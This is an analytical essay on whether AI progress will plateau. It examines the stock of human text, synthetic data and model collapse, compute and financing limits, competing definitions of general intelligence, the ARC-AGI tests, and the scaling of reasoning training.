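If models need many examples, the second premise matters, because people have written a limited amount of text. The standard estimate of how much comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated June 2024). It puts Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. Multiplying these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. The study's median is higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from simulating the uncertainty in each value. The 95% range is 130 to 2,100 trillion.

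| Source | Estimated stock, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 |
| Indexed web | 510 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 |

Much of the text on the web is low quality, and Villalobos and colleagues think a developer can use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting the model much. But training a model on the same text several times can be useful, which they count as multiplying the stock by up to five. After both adjustments, Epoch AI estimates an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, they would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median, or about a year earlier if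 developers train models on more text than is compute-optimal.

In 2028 the stock of text would be around 400 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of 20 trillion parameters, which would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a hundredth of that. Training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, so a run large enough to use the whole stock would arrive in 2028, and the 2024 forecast still looks about right.

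Under the 2022 scaling law, a hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the gap to the irreducible loss. So on the narrow reading of "current models", the supply of human text allows roughly one more halving beyond the largest known run. The high estimate of 1,000 trillion tokens allows about one and a half halvings, and the low estimate allows less than half of one. These figures assume that all the compute in that run went into pre-training at 20 tokens per parameter, which may not be true. The leading developers publish too little for anyone to check how close they are to the limit.

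### Other sources of data

Villalobos and colleagues do not expect progress to stop when the text runs out, but some of the alternatives they consider would help only briefly. Adding all images and video to the indexed web would multiply the stock of data by about four, even if a token of video taught a model as much as a token of text. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, that would last less than two years. Social media and private messages might hold about two quadrillion tokens, enough for another year and a half. Training on people's messages would also gravely violate their privacy, and rival companies hold the data, so no single developer is likely to get all of it.

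They also consider paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, comparable to Common Crawl, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. In 2024 they called this uneconomical, and it probably still is, though the sum no longer looks unrealistic compared with what the industry spends on chips.

Scientific data are far more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast of 2 to 40 million terabytes of new genomic data a year by 2025. It is unclear whether training a model on genomes would make it better at anything people would ask it to do, and they say that researchers would need scaling laws for such transfer to find out.

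Data from interaction have no obvious limit. A model can learn from its users' messages or from its own attempts at problems, as in reinforcement learning, and a more independent model could learn from sensors and experiments. Villalobos and colleagues think AI systems will need data of this kind to know more about the world than people do, but they do not estimate how much could be collected or how fast.

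Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from September 2025, extrapolated to training runs with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models then. If that means 1,000 times Grok 4's compute, a compute-optimal run would take about 1,300 trillion tokens, more than even the high estimate of the available text. The report concludes that a combination of synthetic and multimodal data (images, sound and video as well as text) can overcome the shortage. Since images and video add so little, that conclusion depends mostly on synthetic data. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, commissioned the report, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*

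### Synthetic data and model collapse

Synthetic text is plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But training on it may cause model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Let the data be people's heights and let the "model" be a bell curve, which has only an average and a spread. Someone measures 100 people, fits the curve, draws 100 invented heights from it, throws the real ones away and fits a new curve to the invented ones. Each new average is off from the last by about a tenth of the spread. Nothing pulls it back, so the errors add up like the steps of a random walk. With $n$ heights per round and a true spread (standard deviation) of $\sigma$, the expected squared drift after $T$ rounds is

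$$\frac{T\sigma^2}{n}$$

After 100 rounds, the average has typically drifted by one $\sigma$ and the spread has shrunk by about 40%. Very tall and very short people have become much rarer than they should be.

Now suppose that nobody throws anything away, and each round adds 100 invented heights to the pile. The error of round $t$ then moves the overall average only $1/t$ as far, because it is one batch among $t$. If the spread stays about the same, the expected squared drift is

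$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{T^2}\right)$$

The sum in brackets never exceeds 1.65, so the typical drift stays below 0.13 of the spread however long the process runs.

Most of the alarming results concern the first procedure. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for bell curves when synthetic data fully replace real data, but argues that keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome. A survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), also reports that collapse is inevitable without real data, and that a high enough share of it keeps training stable. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, object that full replacement is nothing like what developers do. Developers are adding to their training data and have no reason to delete the text they already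 hold. Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second generation on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all. Another team cited the same chart as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising. Researchers who repeatedly trained a small language model on its own output saw its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) settle at 12.5% to 50% above the starting level, which is a real loss of quality but less severe than the downward spiral newspapers described.

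*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result that seems to contradict all this, a proof of "strong" model collapse in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt further progress. The two findings are about different things, and the heights example shows how both may be true. Suppose one height in every thousand comes from a faulty model whose average is off by a full $\sigma$. The overall average will then stay off by a thousandth of $\sigma$, however many heights someone collects. Collecting more stops helping, but only after about a million heights, when chance errors have become as small as the built-in one. A fixed share of flawed data thus sets a minimum error, which may be very small. This kind of collapse is more relevant to the plateau argument, which is about progress stopping rather than models getting worse. The minimum error for a leading language model depends on how flawed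 its synthetic text is, so the 0.1% figure alone doesn't determine it.

Synthetic data poses the greatest risk to rare data. Schaeffer and colleagues dismiss most of the catastrophic scenarios but still consider the loss of rare data a serious threat. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) applies the concern to languages with little written text, where generated text can easily outweigh genuine text. Filters meant to remove synthetic text may worsen the loss, since they can mistake unusual but authentic usage for machine output. Udandarao and colleagues found that models are already weakest on rare concepts, so careless use of synthetic data would worsen the shortage it was meant to relieve.

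Synthetic data work best where something outside the model can check them. A program can reject a wrong proof or test code by running it, and the output that passes contains information that the unchecked output lacked. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind trained to solve geometry problems purely on synthetic data. They are less sure about ordinary language, which is harder to check. OpenAI has disclosed that earlier GPT models supplied some of Astra's training data, so a leading developer finds synthetic data usable, though the disclosure doesn't show how much human text they can replace.

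### Chips, power and money

Training compute also has limits. Epoch AI attributes about a third of its growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Leading runs should reach that length around 2027, and after that developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

The supply of chips is still growing quickly, though more slowly than at the start of the boom. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that the largest single data centre had the computing capacity of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months. Meta plans a site equivalent to 3.7 million H100s for January 2028. If it opens on time, the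 doubling time will have lengthened only to about eight months. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana draws about 1.1 gigawatts, and AI as a whole uses tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to New York state's usage. Power and construction delays could easily push these dates back, but the plans do not show growth ending before 2028.

A harder limit comes from the size of the economy. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute only tripled each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that this was possible because OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15% to 20% of the total, leaving room for their share to grow. If the two kept outpacing the world total at that rate, they would hold about 80% of it within five years. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the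 world's supply of chips, and keeping up the fourfold pace would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

For now, investors are willing to pay for more compute. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced $50 billion of infrastructure, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for it. Most of the lenders had protection from Broadcom or Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of the chips they design. On the chip loans, the largest protected group accepted 5.75% interest, while lenders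 without protection and with a later claim on repayment wanted 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but loans made while revenue is multiplying are weak evidence of what lenders would do if growth stopped. The largest cloud companies also have less room to pay from their own income. In June, Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

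Serving customers also takes up chips that could be used for training, although customers' payments help to buy more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold.

None of these limits would stop progress on a particular date, but they could slow it a great deal. Even with flat spending, developers could keep adding chips for years, and each new generation would be better than the last. If the data keep up, the gap in loss halves about every three years when compute grows fourfold a year, and about every five years when it grows 2.5-fold. If spending stayed flat and compute grew only because chips became about 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have in the past, each halving would take almost eighteen years.

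## Whether better prediction leads to general intelligence

Human text probably allows about one more halving of the gap between a model's loss and the irreducible loss, and synthetic data may allow a few more. The third premise of the plateau argument is that general intelligence needs more than this. Whether that is true depends on what counts as general intelligence, which people define very differently, and on how a lower loss affects a model's abilities.

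### Definitions of general intelligence

Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are based on breadth of competence. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Their "Competent" level requires a system to match at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Expert" starts at the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. In 2023 they placed ChatGPT at the lowest general level, "Emerging", which means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this scheme treats every system as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of generality instead.

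*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this standard into ten domains, taken from a leading theory of human mental abilities, and gives each ten points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
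| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could be generally intelligent, however well it did in other areas. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that adding up domain scores lets strength in one domain hide a complete absence of ability in another. Multiplying the scores instead would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero, because it scores zero in at least one domain.

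That zero matters more to the plateau argument than the total score does. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training cannot store new memories in them, so lowering its loss would not raise the zero. On this definition, pre-training alone falls short of general intelligence, however much data or however many chips it uses, because it does not give the model this ability.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also use ten faculties but don't combine the scores into a single total. They compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report its percentile on each faculty. One profile they describe is a system that beats the median on all ten. Fewer than half of people would meet this standard. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would, but they are correlated in people, so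 the real share is larger. A machine may therefore have to do better than most people before anyone calls it human-level.

Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this is measurable, but they note that some abilities have no clear price and a capable system might go unused for legal or social reasons. They equate the charter's standard with their Virtuoso level, two levels above the Competent level they think fits most other definitions. Expert surveys often use a lower economic standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes one that requires systems only to perform most professions "at least as well as a typical human".

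In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different kind of definition, based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two players reach the same strength at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 50 million. A test of competence would rate them equally, but on Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is the hardest one for people who expect scaling to produce general intelligence, because adding data can improve a particular skill without making the system any quicker to learn the next one.

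### How the ARC-AGI tests work

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In a made-up example, blue shapes float above a grey line in the first grid and rest on the line in the second. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but often combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 in the first version. Test takers have two attempts at each puzzle because some are ambiguous, as *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains.

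The foundation reports that language models answering without reasoning steps still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in pre-training. It concludes that such models can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. This is good evidence for the third premise on the narrow reading of "current models", but not on the broad reading, since models that reason before answering do well on the same puzzles.

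High scores can also come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer could generate millions of them, have a model solve them and train it on the solutions that pass a check. The foundation suspects that something like this has happened, on purpose or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning used the numbers that ARC files assign to colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not mentioned this numbering.

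ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It must find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed it the first time they saw it. Random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

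The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the system took, and $h$ is roughly the median number among people who finished the level. If people need 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. Only moves in the game count as actions, and there is no limit on how long a system can think before each one.

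### One system under several definitions

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of definition matters. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

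Astra therefore passed the best available test of intelligence under the efficiency definition. But ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the real world often has neither. The definition covers any skill a human can acquire, and the games test only a small sample of those skills. The measure also excludes everything Astra learned in training and the cost of running it. The run behind the 96% figure cost about $17,000 for 55 games, or roughly $315 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

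The result also depended on letting Astra keep its private reasoning between turns. It scored 62.7% in a plainer setup where it kept only the notes it chose to write. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's score in the first setup with an older model's score in the plainer one. Burnell and colleagues favour judging the whole system, including its tools, though they admit this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

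It is unclear whether Astra meets the competence definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because in August 2026 their website listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. If Astra scored zero on long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did, its total score could be at most 90%. The economic definition is about performance in jobs, which tests with coloured grids hardly measure.

Public reactions followed the same pattern. On 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived", and Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with Huang, though only barely, and objects that Marcus, who helped write the ten-domain definition, then argued from a stricter list of his own.

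These disagreements affect the third premise. The toy model of the plateau argument placed general intelligence ten steps above today's systems. By Forrester's standard the distance is already zero, so progress can no longer stall "well before" general intelligence. Some distance remains by the charter's standard, or if memory is required. Anyone who defends the premise therefore has to choose one definition and use it throughout.

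### Prediction and compression

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that internet text records the outputs of human thought, such as arguments, calculations and recalled facts, so a model that predicts the text better also models those outputs better. The case that prediction is enough for general intelligence starts from this observation.

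A language model trained on the sentence "4,817 times 263 is 1,266,871" has to predict the answer digit by digit, if each digit is one token. If the model can predict only that the answer has seven digits and starts with 1, each of the other six digits has ten equally likely options, which adds about 20 bits to the prediction loss. A model that can multiply avoids this loss, so training rewards multiplication even though nobody set out to teach it. The same applies to predicting chess moves in a newspaper column or the last line of a proof.

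Prediction is also equivalent to compression. If a model gives the next token a probability $p$, a program can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, and anyone with the same model can recover it. The average loss is therefore the size of the compressed text per token. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.937 nats per token is 2.79 bits, so its 1.4 trillion training tokens would fit into about 490 gigabytes. The model itself adds 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter, for a total of 630 gigabytes, compared with about 5,600 for the raw text at four bytes per token.

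Compression matters here because the shortest way to describe data is often to describe the process that produced them. The first million digits of pi look random and take about 415 kilobytes to store, even when packed efficiently, but a program of a few hundred characters can calculate them all. By analogy, a model that compressed human writing as far as possible would have to capture much of the thinking behind it.

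This argument is strong for a model that predicts as well as possible, but weaker on how models approach that limit. It doesn't show which abilities a model gains first as its loss falls, or how close to the irreducible loss it must come before it reasons well. If one token in a million is a digit of the kind above, perfect arithmetic lowers the average loss by about 0.000003 bits. A developer would never notice that on a chart of loss, and training only weakly favors learning it. The pi program also compresses its data almost perfectly but can do nothing else. A compressor is only as general as its data, so the argument works best for a source as varied as human writing.

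### Whether imitation has a ceiling

A model that predicts human text well must also predict its mistakes. If most people on the web give the wrong answer to a medical question, a model with a very low loss will usually give the wrong answer too. Sceptics conclude that a model trained to imitate people cannot become much better than they are.

One reply is that the training objective does not limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a textbook says, "The number 8,633 is the product of the primes 89 and 97." The author chose two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict the primes. Likewise, a scientist writes up a result after seeing it in the laboratory, while a model has to predict it from the description of the method.

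Models can also improve on their sources by combining them. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, and so will a model that always gives the most common answer. But people often make the same mistake because they read the same things. When most of them believe a myth, the model will always repeat it and so be wrong more often than the people it learned from.

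Training on prediction sets no fixed limit on a model's ability, but it may well have a practical one. The factoring example proves that a perfect predictor would have to surpass people, but the scaling laws suggest that real models will remain far from perfect. Nobody knows a fast way to factor products of primes with hundreds of digits, so that part of the loss will probably not fall. Pre-training is also weak where people have written nothing correct, because the model is then never rewarded for the right answer. Reasoning training avoids much of this difficulty by rewarding answers that pass a check, even if no person has thought of them.

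### How single abilities change as loss falls

Experiments confirm that loss is an unreliable guide to particular abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that average scores over many tasks rise smoothly with scale, while scores on single tasks may improve, stall or get worse. Scores can worsen when a model learns a common pattern too well. For example, when asked for a famous proverb with a different last word, a model that knows the proverb better may be more likely to give the usual ending.

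Hu and colleagues then tested forecasts of models' scores on 66 tasks. They trained a small network on the histories of 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted the scores over the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. The standard method, which uses an S-shaped curve to convert average loss into a score, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The network used the model's probability for each of 256,000 tokens. Average loss omits this detail, so two models with the same average loss may differ in what they predict well.

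In one comparison, the network received only the scores so far, with no information about loss. It still beat the S-shaped curve on nine of the ten tests with separately listed errors. Loss still has some use, because the curve did much better on runs like those used to fit it than on new families of models. The largest model in the study also had only 12 billion parameters. Even so, the irregularity is a problem for optimists who define general intelligence as requiring every ability, because a single stalled ability would then prevent it.

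### Compounding errors

Some critics believe the design of language models limits them however low their loss falls. Yann LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that models which write one token at a time are bound to go astray. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

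$$P=(1-e)^n$$

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer only 0.004% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the figure for 1,000 tokens to 37%, but a 10,000-token answer is still almost never correct. LeCun proposes replacing token-by-token generation with models that predict representations.

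The formula is correct, but its assumption that every mistake is permanent is too harsh. Suppose the model makes an error on 1% of tokens but later corrects 99% of those errors. The rate of lasting errors falls to 0.01%, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 90% of the time. An answer of 10,000 tokens is correct only 37% of the time, so correcting most errors delays the decline but doesn't stop it.

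Checking the work in stages takes far fewer tokens than checking only the finished answer. For the 1,000-token answer with a 1% error rate and no repairs, a program that could check only the finished answer would require about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million tokens. If the program could check every 100 tokens, and the model rewrote only the failed piece, each piece would take about 2.7 attempts and the whole answer about 2,700 tokens. The number of tokens needed would then grow in proportion to the answer's length instead of exponentially.

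How well a model can correct its mistakes depends on the quality of the check. Computer code and formal proofs allow reliable checks, and a game gives some feedback after every move, which may help explain how Astra got through levels that took people dozens of actions. A long legal argument offers no such test, and the model may repeat its mistake when it reviews its own work. LeCun's argument therefore has some force for long tasks without outside feedback, but it doesn't show that language models in general must fail.

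### What a transformer can compute

A mathematical argument concerns how much sequential work a transformer can do before it writes a token. The network has a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, and each layer processes all positions at once, so the number of operations that can follow one another is the same however long the problem is.

Given five cups in a row and a list of 10,000 swaps, a person making the swaps one at a time needs 10,000 steps to find the final order. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 14 rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers must run out of layers if the list is long enough.

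The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer of limited numerical precision, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems at any input length, using a manageable number of simple gates, some of which output whichever value most of their inputs have. Most theorists believe that the cup problem is outside this class, though nobody has proved it.

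In later work, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that intermediate steps widen the range of solvable problems. When a model writes down a step, it can read the step back, so every token it writes adds another pass through the network. A number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input length helps very little. With a number proportional to the length, the model can solve the cup problem by noting the order after each swap. If the number may grow as any polynomial in the length, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which covers most practical computing. (The two stronger results assume small changes to the standard network.)

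The limit applies to a single pass, but current models do not have to answer in a single pass. The theorems also concern what some setting of the parameters could do, and training may never find that setting. A network of 100 layers has room for the 14 rounds of the clever method, so for 10,000 swaps the difficulty of learning the method may matter more than the theoretical limit. Writing out the steps is easier to learn but brings back the problem of compounding errors. With an average of one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 swaps, the final order would be right only 37% of the time.

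### Text and the physical world

The last of these arguments is that text lacks any connection to the things it describes. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would find each word defined by other words they didn't know. According to this argument, a language model has the same problem, and more text doesn't solve it because it only adds more words.

Text contains more of the world's structure than the comparison implies. Travel writing, timetables and news reports together contain a good deal of information about which cities are near each other, and representing that information helps a model predict such text. Merullo's work on relations such as countries and their capitals found orderly internal representations of this kind in language models. These fall short of understanding in a philosophical sense, but Morris and colleagues deliberately define AGI by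 what a system can do, so their definition doesn't require a system to understand as people do.

A more modest version of the argument is harder to answer. Some facts hardly ever appear in writing, such as how a stuck lid feels just before it gives way. A model cannot learn a fact from text that contains no trace of it, however large or well designed the model is. Images, video and sensors can supply some of what is missing. But GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for visual processing in the ten-domain test, with zero for visual reasoning, so access to images had not closed the gap by 2025.

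How much this matters depends on the definition of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out touch and motor skills. Morris and colleagues say that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required, though they allow that a body may be necessary for learning some mental tasks. Marcus once proposed five tests for AGI, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. A system that predicts text could not pass that test without controlling a robot.

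## Reasoning training and the record since 2022

Critics have forecast a plateau since at least 2022, so their forecasts can now be compared with what followed. Most were about pre-training, but since late 2024 developers have also relied heavily on reasoning training and inference compute.

### What the critics predicted

Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022) was more cautious than its title. He wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was perhaps near diminishing returns. His evidence was that models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He gave no date and no test result that would prove him wrong. He predicted that a hybrid of neural networks and programs that manipulate explicit symbols, as algebra does, would work better. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the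 essay was about why scaling would not lead to general intelligence.

The reports of late 2024 were also about pre-training. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes two of them. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. OpenAI employees told The Information that Orion, a model in development, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better at coding. Neither report predicted a general stall. Sutskever said everyone was looking for the next thing to scale, and the newsletter's author expected progress to continue, but more slowly than in the previous twelve years.

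A year before most of the results below, Marcus (2025) made a forecast that is easier to check, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. He accepted that letting models reason for longer would help for a while on some problems, but thought it "probably not enough to rescue the rickety enterprise of generative AI". Developers were demonstrating the method on mathematics and code, where they could generate large amounts of verified data, and he doubted that it would work in the open-ended real world. He predicted a major correction in the industry, "possibly soon".

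### How reasoning training works

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical round of reasoning training. For each of 48 mathematics problems, the model writes 16 attempts, each with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer. A program scores every attempt, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

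$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the average score of the 16 attempts, and $s$ is their standard deviation. If four attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, and limits the size of any one change. The updated model then attempts new problems.

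This training grades only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets as much credit as a sound derivation. But over thousands of problems, habits such as checking a calculation appear more often in correct attempts, so the model learns them.

If all 16 attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. Reasoning training therefore depends on pre-training to produce a model that sometimes succeeds. It also depends on a supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, with answers a program can check.

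### Returns to more training

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) measuring how this training scales. They tested a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and found that its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $C$ is the compute spent so far. $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

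Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, $B$ is 1, and the midpoint is 10,000 GPU-hours. Under the formula, the model reaches 40% at the midpoint, 56.4% at 100,000 GPU-hours and 59.6% at a million. Well past the midpoint, the distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to $C^{-B}$, which is how loss approaches its floor under the 2022 scaling law.

The 61% ceiling applies only to one model, one set of training problems and one recipe, so it isn't proof of a plateau. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Other changes, such as the order of the problems, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. Model size also matters. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth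 of the reinforcement-learning compute. Any single run eventually stops improving, so developers have to keep finding bigger models, better recipes or new problems.

Toby Ord doubts that AI companies can afford to keep scaling up reinforcement learning for long. In his 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he compares two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Scores on a mathematics contest rose about half as steeply with reinforcement-learning compute as with inference compute, both on logarithmic scales. An improvement that takes 100 times the inference compute would therefore take 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. Ord estimates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take roughly a million times the reinforcement-learning compute. Reinforcement learning needs so much compute partly because checking whether a 10,000-token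 attempt is right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, whereas pre-training provides feedback on every token.

Ord's estimate rests on one contest and on charts whose compute axis has no numbers, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but he seems right that this training soon requires a lot of compute. Developers could scale it up at first because they started from so little. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train its R1-Zero model, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pre-training compute.

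### Inference compute

A trained model can also use more compute on each question, either by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{Pass@}N=1-(1-p)^N$$

A model that is right 5% of the time has a 51% chance of at least one right answer in 14 attempts, and a 99% chance in 90. The user benefits only if something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the right one. A majority vote probably can't, because an answer that turns up 5% of the time is unlikely to be the most common.

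The gains from longer reasoning are roughly logarithmic. In OpenAI's chart for o1, steady gains in score took exponentially more inference compute, according to the Obsolete Newsletter. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output for o1, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost 60 cents. Two more tenfold steps would bring the cost to $60, which is far too much for a recipe but very cheap for a new theorem. Inference costs had also dropped almost a thousandfold in less than two years, according to the newsletter. At that rate, the $60 answer would later cost about 6 cents.

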